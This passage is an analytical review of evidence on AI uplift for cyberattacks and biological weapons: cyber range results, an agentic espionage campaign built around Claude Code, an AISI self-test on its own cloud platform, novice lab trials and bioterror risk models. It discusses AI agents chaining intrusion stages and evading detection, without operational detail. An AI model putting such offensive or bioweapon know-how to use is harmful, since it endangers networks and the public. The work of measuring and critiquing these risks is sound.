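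GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex did best of the six systems, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside networks. With more specific hints, these figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. For the web tasks, the hints identified the vulnerable pages and, at the most detailed level, the type of flaw. The researchers also report that agents often missed parts of an application that weren't in plain view. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the weakness, which tests don't measure if they direct the agent to a known flaw.

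The chance of a successful intrusion can't be calculated by multiplying 16.1% by 31.7%, which gives 5.1%. The first figure is the share of vulnerabilities found, but an attacker may need only one, and the applications have about seven each on average. If the agent had an independent 16.1% chance of finding each vulnerability, it would have a 71% chance of finding at least one in an application with seven. The true figure could be lower, because some applications may have only flaws that are hard to find, and not every flaw gives access to the network behind it. The second figure is also a share, of tasks solved, so it doesn't measure how often the agent took over a whole network.

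Liu and colleagues' two tracks cover both halves of an intrusion, but the published rates can't be combined to estimate how often an agent would complete the whole attack. For that estimate, evaluators would need to count how often the agent gains any usable access, then start the second test from the kinds of access it gains.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones was built with a route to the goal. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, though a real intruder may face both.

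Even a small risk of discovery at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose an agent can complete all 32 steps, but each step carries a 3% chance that defenders notice and stop it. It would finish only 38% of the time (0.97^32), compared with 100% on an undefended range. In a real attack, the chance of being stopped also depends on speed, because an agent that finishes overnight leaves defenders less time to react than one that takes a month.

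AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security than The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that it has no planted attack route. AISI spent five months building and securing the range, but CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as writing that it "was solved the first time we used it."

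Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that weren't interrupted. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

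After 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval for the completion rate is 74% to 100%. Stage probabilities that multiply to 10% or 20% are therefore wrong for a network like this one, at least for an agent with this much time and no safeguards. AISI can't tell which stages are hardest from a range that a model always completes, so it will again need a harder one.

The result still largely leaves out the entry stage. The models had no login credentials, but a mistake in the network's configuration gave them access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach only by first breaking into outer machines. AISI plans a version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, to measure the two parts of the attack separately on the same network.

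Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the network has no real users or cloud services. The NCSC therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The agency still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

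Some of the omissions make the result too low. AISI describes it as a lower bound because better scaffolding, a larger budget or a skilled person directing the agent could all improve the agent's performance. AISI didn't measure uplift for human attackers.

Other tests suggest that AI models have improved much less at staying hidden than at breaking in. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all its individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion tasks it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also recorded no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Ranges without defenders don't test evasion, so estimates from them rely on the skills that have improved most.

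A few researchers have added defenders. Some of Liu and colleagues' networks contain antivirus software, decoy machines or an operator who reacts to suspicious activity. Their agents got past some of the protective software but also attacked decoys and left warning signs. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), an AI defender starts 30 minutes before the AI attacker, watches the network's logs, and can block connections or lock accounts. The researchers record how long the defender takes to notice the attacker and what gave the attacker away. An analyst could use such data to estimate how likely that defender is to discover the attacker at each stage, a risk that is zero in undefended ranges.

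### Misuse records and the GTG-1002 campaign

Real attacks involve the defenders, alarms and untidy networks that ranges leave out, but investigators usually learn of these attacks afterwards and rarely know how many similar attempts failed. Investigators can still check which stages attackers use AI for and whether anyone has linked those stages outside a laboratory.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 actions to the ATT&CK framework. Between them, the accounts used AI for all 14 ATT&CK tactics, but mostly for preparation and concealment. Sixty-nine percent used it to develop tools such as malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network.

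This pattern is hard to capture in the SaferAI ransomware model, which treats preparation as always successful. If experts don't account for better preparation in their other estimates, the model will leave out much of what attackers were using AI for.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential harm. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The 54 accounts that used AI to move between machines scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

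The highest score, 100, went to a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose espionage campaign the company reported in November 2025. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software around Claude Code to link the stages, so the agent could act on what it found without waiting for instructions.

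People still set the campaign's strategy and controlled the final removal of data, while the agent handled much of the work in between, from reconnaissance to movement inside the network. The end-to-end success of such a campaign depends on both the people and the agent, so a range that tests the agent alone doesn't measure it. People may help the agent when it gets stuck, but they also slow it down whenever it needs their approval.

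The claim that linking stages distinguishes the most dangerous attackers rests mainly on one case, GTG-1002. Across all 832 accounts, Guru and colleagues found that high scores were associated with hands-on work inside networks, and that high-risk attackers didn't necessarily use Claude at many stages. Anthropic's own scoring method also gives more points for tools that can automate actions, which may explain part of GTG-1002's lead. Removing technical skill from the calculation left the top six accounts in the same order, so counting skill doesn't explain their ranking, but the points for automation still might.

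The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail. The study's risk scores aren't success rates, and it doesn't report the proportion of these attackers who achieved their goals, which an analyst would need to check a product of stage probabilities. The study does support measuring the link between stages separately. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that links stages by itself, so a model that takes all its terms from ATT&CK will leave out this ability.

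### A five-step attack on AISI's own systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test that falls between a cyber range and a real attack. Over two weeks, AISI staff used AI models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform that held no real data. The copy had the same monitoring as the live version and contained mistakes that nobody had planted. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access, so this test also left out the entry stage.

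The models found a way for one user to reach other users' work and data through five independent steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Those figures exclude staff time, which was considerable for one of the methods. When models only read the source code, they reported many serious flaws that turned out to be minor or unusable, and experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. The models found the five-step route using the two methods that let them act on the system and see what happened.

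AISI doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a completion rate from this case. The case is good evidence that the ability to link steps, which AISI had seen in its ranges, carries over to at least one system not designed as a test. It also provides some evidence on detection, which the early ranges lack. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one picked up some of its more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't say whether a security team would have reacted to those alerts in time to stop the fifth step.

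## Measuring uplift at one stage of a biological pathway

AISI could attack a copy of its own research platform because a copied network behaves like the original and the attack harms nobody. Researchers who study biological weapons have no such copy, and they can't ask volunteers to produce a dangerous agent and count how many succeed. Instead, they measure something safer and infer from it how much AI would help at the real stage. They may collect written answers, have experts grade attack plans, set tasks on a computer, or watch people do laboratory work on a harmless substitute.

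### Written answers and graded plans

The cheapest studies ask AI models questions with known answers, and models do very well. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Concluding that such a model would help someone produce a biological agent requires assuming that the person knows what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and can do the lab work. In these studies, specialists have already worked out what to ask.

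Models score lower when questions are more like real work. *LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology research tasks, replaces its predecessor's multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, and some of its tasks require the model to find a document or read a file. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the older test. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, found a similar drop when AI agents had to choose specialised biological software. Many scored about 80% when the question named the function they needed, but all seven did worse when they had to infer the function from a scenario. Refusals don't fully explain the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

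*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 59.2% of the available marks, and the other eight got between 34% and 47%. A written procedure with one fatal mistake could get 90% of the marks and still fail every time, so the marks aren't success rates.

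In the second kind of study, volunteers plan an attack with or without AI, and experts grade the plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews four early exercises of this general kind. The first had about a dozen students and no comparison group working without AI. A RAND exercise with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but didn't fully report its methods or the statistical significance of the result. The models in these studies are now several generations old.

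An analyst who uses such grades must assume that a plan with a higher grade is more likely to work. Nobody can test this assumption by carrying out the plans. Graders also see only the written plan, so they can give credit for steps that its author could not perform.

### Tasks on a computer

Some biological research takes place entirely on a computer, such as analysing genetic data or writing instructions for laboratory machines. Evaluators can have an AI agent do this work itself and repeat the test, much as they would with an intrusion task. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives an agent each such task ten times and awards partial credit. Leading models match or exceed human experts on it.

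This carries over to the real stage only if a design that passes on the computer also works in the laboratory, and the attacker can do everything the computer doesn't. *ABC-Bench* includes one check of the first condition. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully carried out a DNA procedure. But this check covered only one procedure, and most novices don't have a robot.

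*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on designing experiments in simulated versions of real laboratories. Most of the results the agents get back come from real laboratory data. The best model averages less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental mistake was accepting an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out. These simulations are the closest thing to a cyber range for laboratory science, but they don't test hands-on laboratory skill.

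### The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues

A surrogate task is a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help on such tasks in a laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

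Participants worked on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that completing all five wouldn't produce anything dangerous. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. They could try each task as often as they liked.

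The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The staff who measured the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The team had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed three core tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus.

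| Task | Success with AI | Success with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (measuring small volumes) | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest (P = 0.059), and its difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). That result deserves some caution because the team tested each task separately without adjusting for the number of tests, and because excluding people who attended fewer sessions can upset the balance that random assignment created.

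After the trial, the team also fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks. In this model, AI makes success at a typical task of this kind an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This suggests that AI helped people to get started and make progress, but the 21 results aren't independent, because someone who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way.

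The trial also differed from a real production stage in other ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one process, and some tasks were simpler than the real work, so a real attacker would face more difficulty. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the trial allowed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Risk might also rise by less than the uplift measured in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

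### What nine completions can establish

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had a slightly higher completion rate than the other. The AI group's observed completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

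The team had expected more successes. It had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. At the baseline the team observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion. The trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% as reliably as the original plan required.

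The result is more informative in percentage points. The difference between the groups was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so an increase as large as the 21.6 points in the team's plan is very unlikely. But the interval includes a rise of 6.6 points, which would double the number of successful novices.

Successes were more common on the single tasks, but multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives too low an estimate. For the internet group it gives 1.2%, or about one person, but five people finished all three. Multiplying success rates averaged over skilled and unskilled attackers makes the same error. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the published results are enough to calculate the conditional rates.

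| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) |
| Of those, also produced the virus | 14 of 53 (26%) | 9 of 42 (21%) |
| Of those, also completed cloning | 4 of 14 (29%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Product of the three rates | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Product of the three average rates | 2.0% | 1.2% |

In the internet group, 56% of those who completed the other two core tasks also completed cloning, compared with 18% of the whole group. A few capable people account for much of the success at all three tasks. Multiplying the averages would also give an uplift of 1.6, but the observed ratio is below 1.

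The AI group had a lower success rate in the third row, with 4 successes out of 14 compared with 5 out of 9 in the other group. This may be because AI helped less able people through the first two tasks and they then struggled with cloning. Chance could also easily explain the difference, because the groups are so small.

Applying the estimate of 1.42 to each of the three tasks and multiplying would give an uplift of 2.9. The team's own model estimates an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

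### Novices on computer-based tasks

A study published in the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered many written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a science background and could program, and most of them did one longer task, either with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

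Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, or to roughly three and a half times the original level. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares each group's chance of success divided by its chance of failure.

On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat the experts, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On many task sets, the AI models alone scored higher than novices using them.

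Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, because the intervals barely overlap when both results are expressed as ratios of success rates. The models don't explain it either, since both used models from around mid-2025.

Better information can raise the chance of success by the same factor whether or not a task also requires laboratory work. Suppose a task requires a workable plan and the manual skill to carry it out. If AI makes a workable plan 3.5 times as likely and leaves the skill unchanged, success at the whole task also becomes 3.5 times as likely. The uplift will be small only if most people can already find a workable plan without AI, or if the AI's plans often fail in practice.

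There is some evidence for both explanations. Hong and colleagues' internet group had eight weeks, ordinary search engines and unlimited attempts. If 60% of such people eventually find a workable plan and AI raises this to 85%, the uplift can't exceed about 1.4, however hard the manual work is. One of Zhang and colleagues' task sets provides similar evidence. The team gave every participant the scientific paper behind the task, and the group with AI scored no better (0.53) than the group without it (0.58). The comparison is imperfect, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help, but it suggests that much of AI's benefit comes from helping people find the right source.

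The models gave people in the laboratory usable step-by-step instructions for some of the work, but they often got exact specifications wrong, and a novice may not notice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with AI who were completely confident in an answer scored about 45% on average. Someone who acts on a wrong answer in a laboratory may lose days before finding out. Over the eight weeks of the trial, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

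*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Its evidence on novices in the laboratory still comes from the summer 2025 trial. No later laboratory trial of novices seems to have appeared in 2026, so the evidence on physical work comes from models more than a year old.

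### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If producing a biological agent depends on this kind of skill, a model that gives advice in words can't remove the main obstacle, and the danger will look greater on written tests than it is.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on this idea and create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and scientists who have written down the steps for producing viruses. Brent and McKelvey use these examples to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put those things into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and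 judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

Neither argument involves anyone following a model's guidance. The Norwegian case is also a single success picked out afterwards, and it concerns chemistry, which doesn't require keeping cells alive. Still, Brent and McKelvey don't need to show that most people would succeed, since one determined person might be enough.

Zhang and colleagues, citing a 2014 book by Ouagrham-Gormley, describe specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. Peppin and colleagues add that getting information is usually an early step, and that an attacker also needs specialist training, materials and a well-equipped laboratory. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

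On this view, better text would help little, because text can't convey what a trained person sees and feels at the bench, and a beginner whose experiment fails can't tell which step went wrong. Two results from the trial fit this view. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

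The trial's results weaken both sides' arguments. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices who had only the internet managed it. Five people completed all three core tasks without AI or a teacher, so a lack of hands-on training doesn't stop everyone.

But 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks. The AI group had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey had judged capable of guiding a user, yet its completion rate was no higher than the control group's. A model's accurate explanation to experts is therefore weak evidence of how a typical novice will do with its help, although the trial was too small to show whether AI would help a rare, exceptionally able novice.

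The failures don't prove that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Some of the work required exact specifications, which can be written down, and the models often got them wrong. Because nobody received instructions, the trial can't show whether participants never found a good method or found one and couldn't carry it out. A third group with correct written instructions would help to separate the two. If most of that group also failed, the case for tacit knowledge would be much stronger. If most of them succeeded, more accurate models could greatly increase the number of capable novices.

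Both sides' arguments are also mainly about novices, and the trial provides less evidence about people with some training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from AI because they ask better questions and notice mistakes. An attacker with a year of laboratory experience may already have much of the tacit knowledge and lack only the information.

### Comparison with intrusion tests

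| | AI agent attempting an intrusion task | Novices on computer-based biology tasks | Novices in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes to hours per run | Up to 13 hours per task | Eight weeks per person |
| Cost | Often a few dollars per run | Mainly participants' and researchers' time | About 22,600 hours of paid participation, plus staff, materials and a laboratory |
| Reset | Exact copy of the starting machine | New question, but people remember earlier ones | Fresh materials, but people remember earlier attempts |
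| Scoring | A script checks for the flag | Answer keys and scoring rules | Staff measure physical samples |
| Sample size | Hundreds of runs are feasible | 57 people | 153 people |
| Is it the real task? | Yes, on an isolated machine | Sometimes for the digital part, never for the physical part | No, a harmless substitute |

At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, paying the participants in the laboratory trial would cost about $450,000. The same money would pay for about 30,000 runs of an AI agent on an intrusion task, even at $15 a run.

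Part of this contrast comes from the difference between testing machines and testing people, which applies in any field. RAND's cyber trial was about the same size as the laboratory trial and also had low completion rates. But it took each participant hours instead of weeks, so it would be far easier to repeat with more people than the laboratory trial.

Scoring also involves more judgement in the laboratory. Biological samples vary in purity and quantity, so someone must set the threshold for success. Hong and colleagues lowered one of their thresholds after the trial ended, to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials provided. They did so before they knew which group each sample came from, so the change shouldn't favour either group, but it affects the success rates in both.

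The most important difference for measuring uplift is that researchers can update a cyber trial more easily when a new model comes out. RAND updated its trial within months by giving the same challenges to an AI agent. Hong and colleagues can't do the same because a chatbot can't do physical lab work, so they would have to recruit another 153 people for another eight weeks. The robot demonstration in *ABC-Bench* suggests a partial alternative, in which an agent directs a robot through harmless tasks and evaluators repeat the test whenever the robot is free. This would measure what an attacker with a robot could do, but not how much AI helps someone working by hand.

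## Combining biological stages into a risk estimate

Governments tried to combine the stages of a biological attack into a risk estimate long before AI chatbots. A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years, and in 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed one that followed bioterrorist attacks through 17 stages. It multiplied conditional probabilities, as analysts now do for cyber intrusions. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, advised against using the results. The committee's main objection also applies to newer models that include AI.

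### The Homeland Security event tree

The department's analysts adapted a method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents and drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each stage into the possible outcomes. The details are in a chapter of the National Academies committee's review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. The first stage has four possible attack frequencies, the second has eight types of target and the third has 28 biological agents, which makes 896 combinations. Later stages cover acquisition, production, transport and the attack itself. Counting every branch gives about a billion paths, but many end early, for instance because the attacker fails to produce the agent. One agent had 1,184 complete scenarios, and the largest tree had 192,928.

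Each branch has a conditional probability, and multiplying these along a path gives the probability of that path. An agent's risk is the sum, over all its paths, of each path's probability times the number of deaths at its end.

Specialists had to supply thousands of these probabilities for each agent. They gave a range for each one, and a computer drew values from the ranges to build 500 random versions of each tree. The committee called the ranges an unnecessary complication, because using only the average of each range would give the same answer. This is true of expected deaths if the specialists' errors at different branches are unrelated. If the specialists are too optimistic at every branch, multiplying the average probabilities gives a different result from averaging the products across the random trees.

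The main result was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths. The department divided all the figures by an unpublished constant so that the average risks added up to 1. Readers could see that one agent posed twice the risk of another, but not how many deaths either was expected to cause.

### Attackers who respond to defences

The committee found mathematical mistakes in the assessment, but its most basic objection was to how the tree represents attackers. Twelve of the 17 stages are choices the attacker makes, such as the target and the agent, and the tree assigns each choice a fixed probability. Fixed probabilities are reasonable for a hurricane, whose path doesn't depend on flood defences, but terrorists can look at the defences and change their plans. The National Research Council concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

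The estimated benefit of a defence can depend heavily on whether attackers adapt to it. Suppose attackers use agent X in 80% of attacks and agent Y in the other 20%. An attack with X kills 1,000 people on average and an attack with Y kills 600, so the average attack kills 920. The government then stocks a treatment that cuts the deaths from X to 100. If attackers keep using X and Y at the same rates, the average falls to 200 deaths, a reduction of 78%. But if they know about the treatment and switch to Y, the average is 600, a reduction of only 35%.

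The committee suggested three ways to model such responses. In the first, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the best remaining option, and the government responds with whatever it has bought. The second uses game theory, and the third uses standard decision-analysis software. The committee also wanted fewer stages, and it wanted to drop the calculation of repeated attacks because the first attack would change all the assumptions.

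These alternatives assume that terrorists pursue their goals intelligently, which may be as unrealistic as assuming that they choose at random. Many real attackers are incompetent or stick to familiar weapons. The committee recommended the new models in addition to event trees, and it did not object to multiplying properly estimated probabilities along a branch.

The Department of Homeland Security (2008) wrote a technical review of the committee's draft. When the final report came out, the department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, which left it to decide which ones qualified. A revision was already under way, but the committee had heard about the changes planned for the 2008 edition and advised against using that edition too.

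### Righetti's six parameters

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) uses a much smaller model to ask what AI test results imply about the risk of an epidemic. It covers only attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes and releases a virus. An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths within three years. The model multiplies six parameters.

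| Parameter | Meaning | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment | High |
| Laboratory success | Share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Low |
| Operational success | Share of those who could also do it in the real world, including getting materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus | Medium |
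| Radicalization | Share of those who would make a serious attempt in a given year | Low |
| Escalation | Chance that a release causes an epidemic | Low |
| Damages | Deaths if it does | High |

The report's summary tables mislabel the model's third parameter, operational success, which could mislead anyone who reuses the model. They describe it as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", with values of 67% for biology PhDs and 26% for the other groups. The detailed table labels nearly the same figures as a success rate, and the results show that this is correct. Treating the summary values as success rates gives about 124,000 people able to carry out an attack, reasonably close to the 89,000 in Righetti's simulation, whereas treating them as failure rates gives about 306,000.

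The operational rate also applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. Righetti raised it above his estimate for the general population because such people are probably unusually capable or determined. One reviewer disagreed, pointing out that a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a plan secret.

Laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that the number still trying halves each time the duration doubles, so of those who put in a month, about a third are still trying after three months and 8% after a year. In a survey he drew on, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months of effort and 7% after twelve. On these figures, people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of graduates' successes without AI. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to speed up the work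 of the many people who would otherwise give up within months.

### The laboratory and planning scenario

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI coaches people in both laboratory work and planning, and that no new safeguards are in place. He defines each kind of help by a test result. For laboratory work, AI must enable an additional 10% of science graduates in a randomised trial to produce a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. For planning, AI must enable graduates to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores 7 out of 9 on average.

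The trial he specifies would have 100 participants. With 50 in each group, success rates of 1% and 11% would produce an average of 0.5 and 5.5 successes, and even a result of one against six would not be statistically significant (P = 0.11), though the definition also requires that another group can replicate the finding. In Hong and colleagues' trial, which used simpler tasks, the 95% interval for the difference had an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points, so the models of mid-2025 seem to have fallen short of the threshold.

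Operational success stays at 67% and 26% despite AI's help with planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. Better plans raise the rate, but the people who now succeed in the laboratory only because of AI are less capable on average, which would lower it. The same problem arises with the additional intruders whom AI helps into a network. Righetti relies on judgement because no trial has followed such people from one stage to the next.

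### Eleven times the people, seven times the risk

In Righetti's simulation, AI help raises the number of people who could build a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold, but raises the yearly probability of an epidemic only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The displayed central values explain most of the difference. In cells with an arrow, the first figure is without AI help and the second is with it.

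| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science, engineering and maths graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
| People able to attack | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 | 124,000 → 1.13 million |
| Attempts a year per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | |
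| Yearly chance of an epidemic (20% of attempts) | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% | 0.16% → 1.14% |

The totals differ a little from the simulation's, partly because of rounding, but the probability of an epidemic still rises sevenfold. Without AI, the PhDs are only 16% of the people who could attack, but they account for 74% of the risk because Righetti considers them far more likely to try. AI only doubles the number of PhDs who could attack, and almost all the additional people come from the other two groups, whose members are still just a fifth or a fifteenth as likely as the PhDs to try.

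Righetti also doubled the attempt rates of those two groups, reasoning that more people would try if they knew that AI had made success much more likely. Without the doubling, the risk would rise only 4.2-fold. The doubling partly answers the National Research Council's objection, since the attackers respond to a change in their chances of success. But Righetti chose the size of that response, so the attackers' decisions are still an input to the estimate. One of his reviewers considered the same change and rejected it as too speculative.

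There is little direct evidence for the attempt rates. Historical cases suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1 per million people in general, and some forecasters gave rates as high as 100 per million graduates. Righetti settled on 0.03 per million graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss many attempts. Some specialists told him that for one toxin the true number in the United States was more than 30 times the official count.

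The table also helps to interpret the Forecasting Research Institute forecast that paired a fivefold laboratory uplift with a doubling of outbreak risk. Risk also doubles under Righetti's central values if laboratory success rises fivefold for the two less expert groups and nothing else changes. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but a large uplift for these groups can produce a much smaller rise in total risk if experts already account for most of it.

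The effects of changes in ability and intent multiply each other. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial can provide evidence about laboratory success but not about the attempt rate.

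### Medians, averages and the number of deaths

Righetti estimates that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. Multiplying this by the yearly probability of 0.15% gives 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. In the AI scenario, the same multiplication gives about 26,000, but he reports 14,000.

The 2.5 million is probably an average, while the other figures are medians. Righetti's 90% range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with that range has a median of 1 million deaths and an average of about 2.7 million, because a few very large epidemics raise the average. Righetti describes the 2,000 deaths a year as the median of his simulations. Multiplying the two probabilities by the median of 1 million gives 1,500 and 10,500, which is closer to his results. Multiplying a median probability by an average number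 of deaths gives neither the median nor the average of annual deaths.

A second scenario supports this explanation. In it, AI or other tools also help attackers find a more dangerous virus, which raises the chance that a release causes an epidemic from 20% to 30%. The yearly probability should rise by half, to almost 1.6%, but Righetti reports 1.3%. His range for the new chance is 10% to 60%. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 24%, which gives 1.3%.

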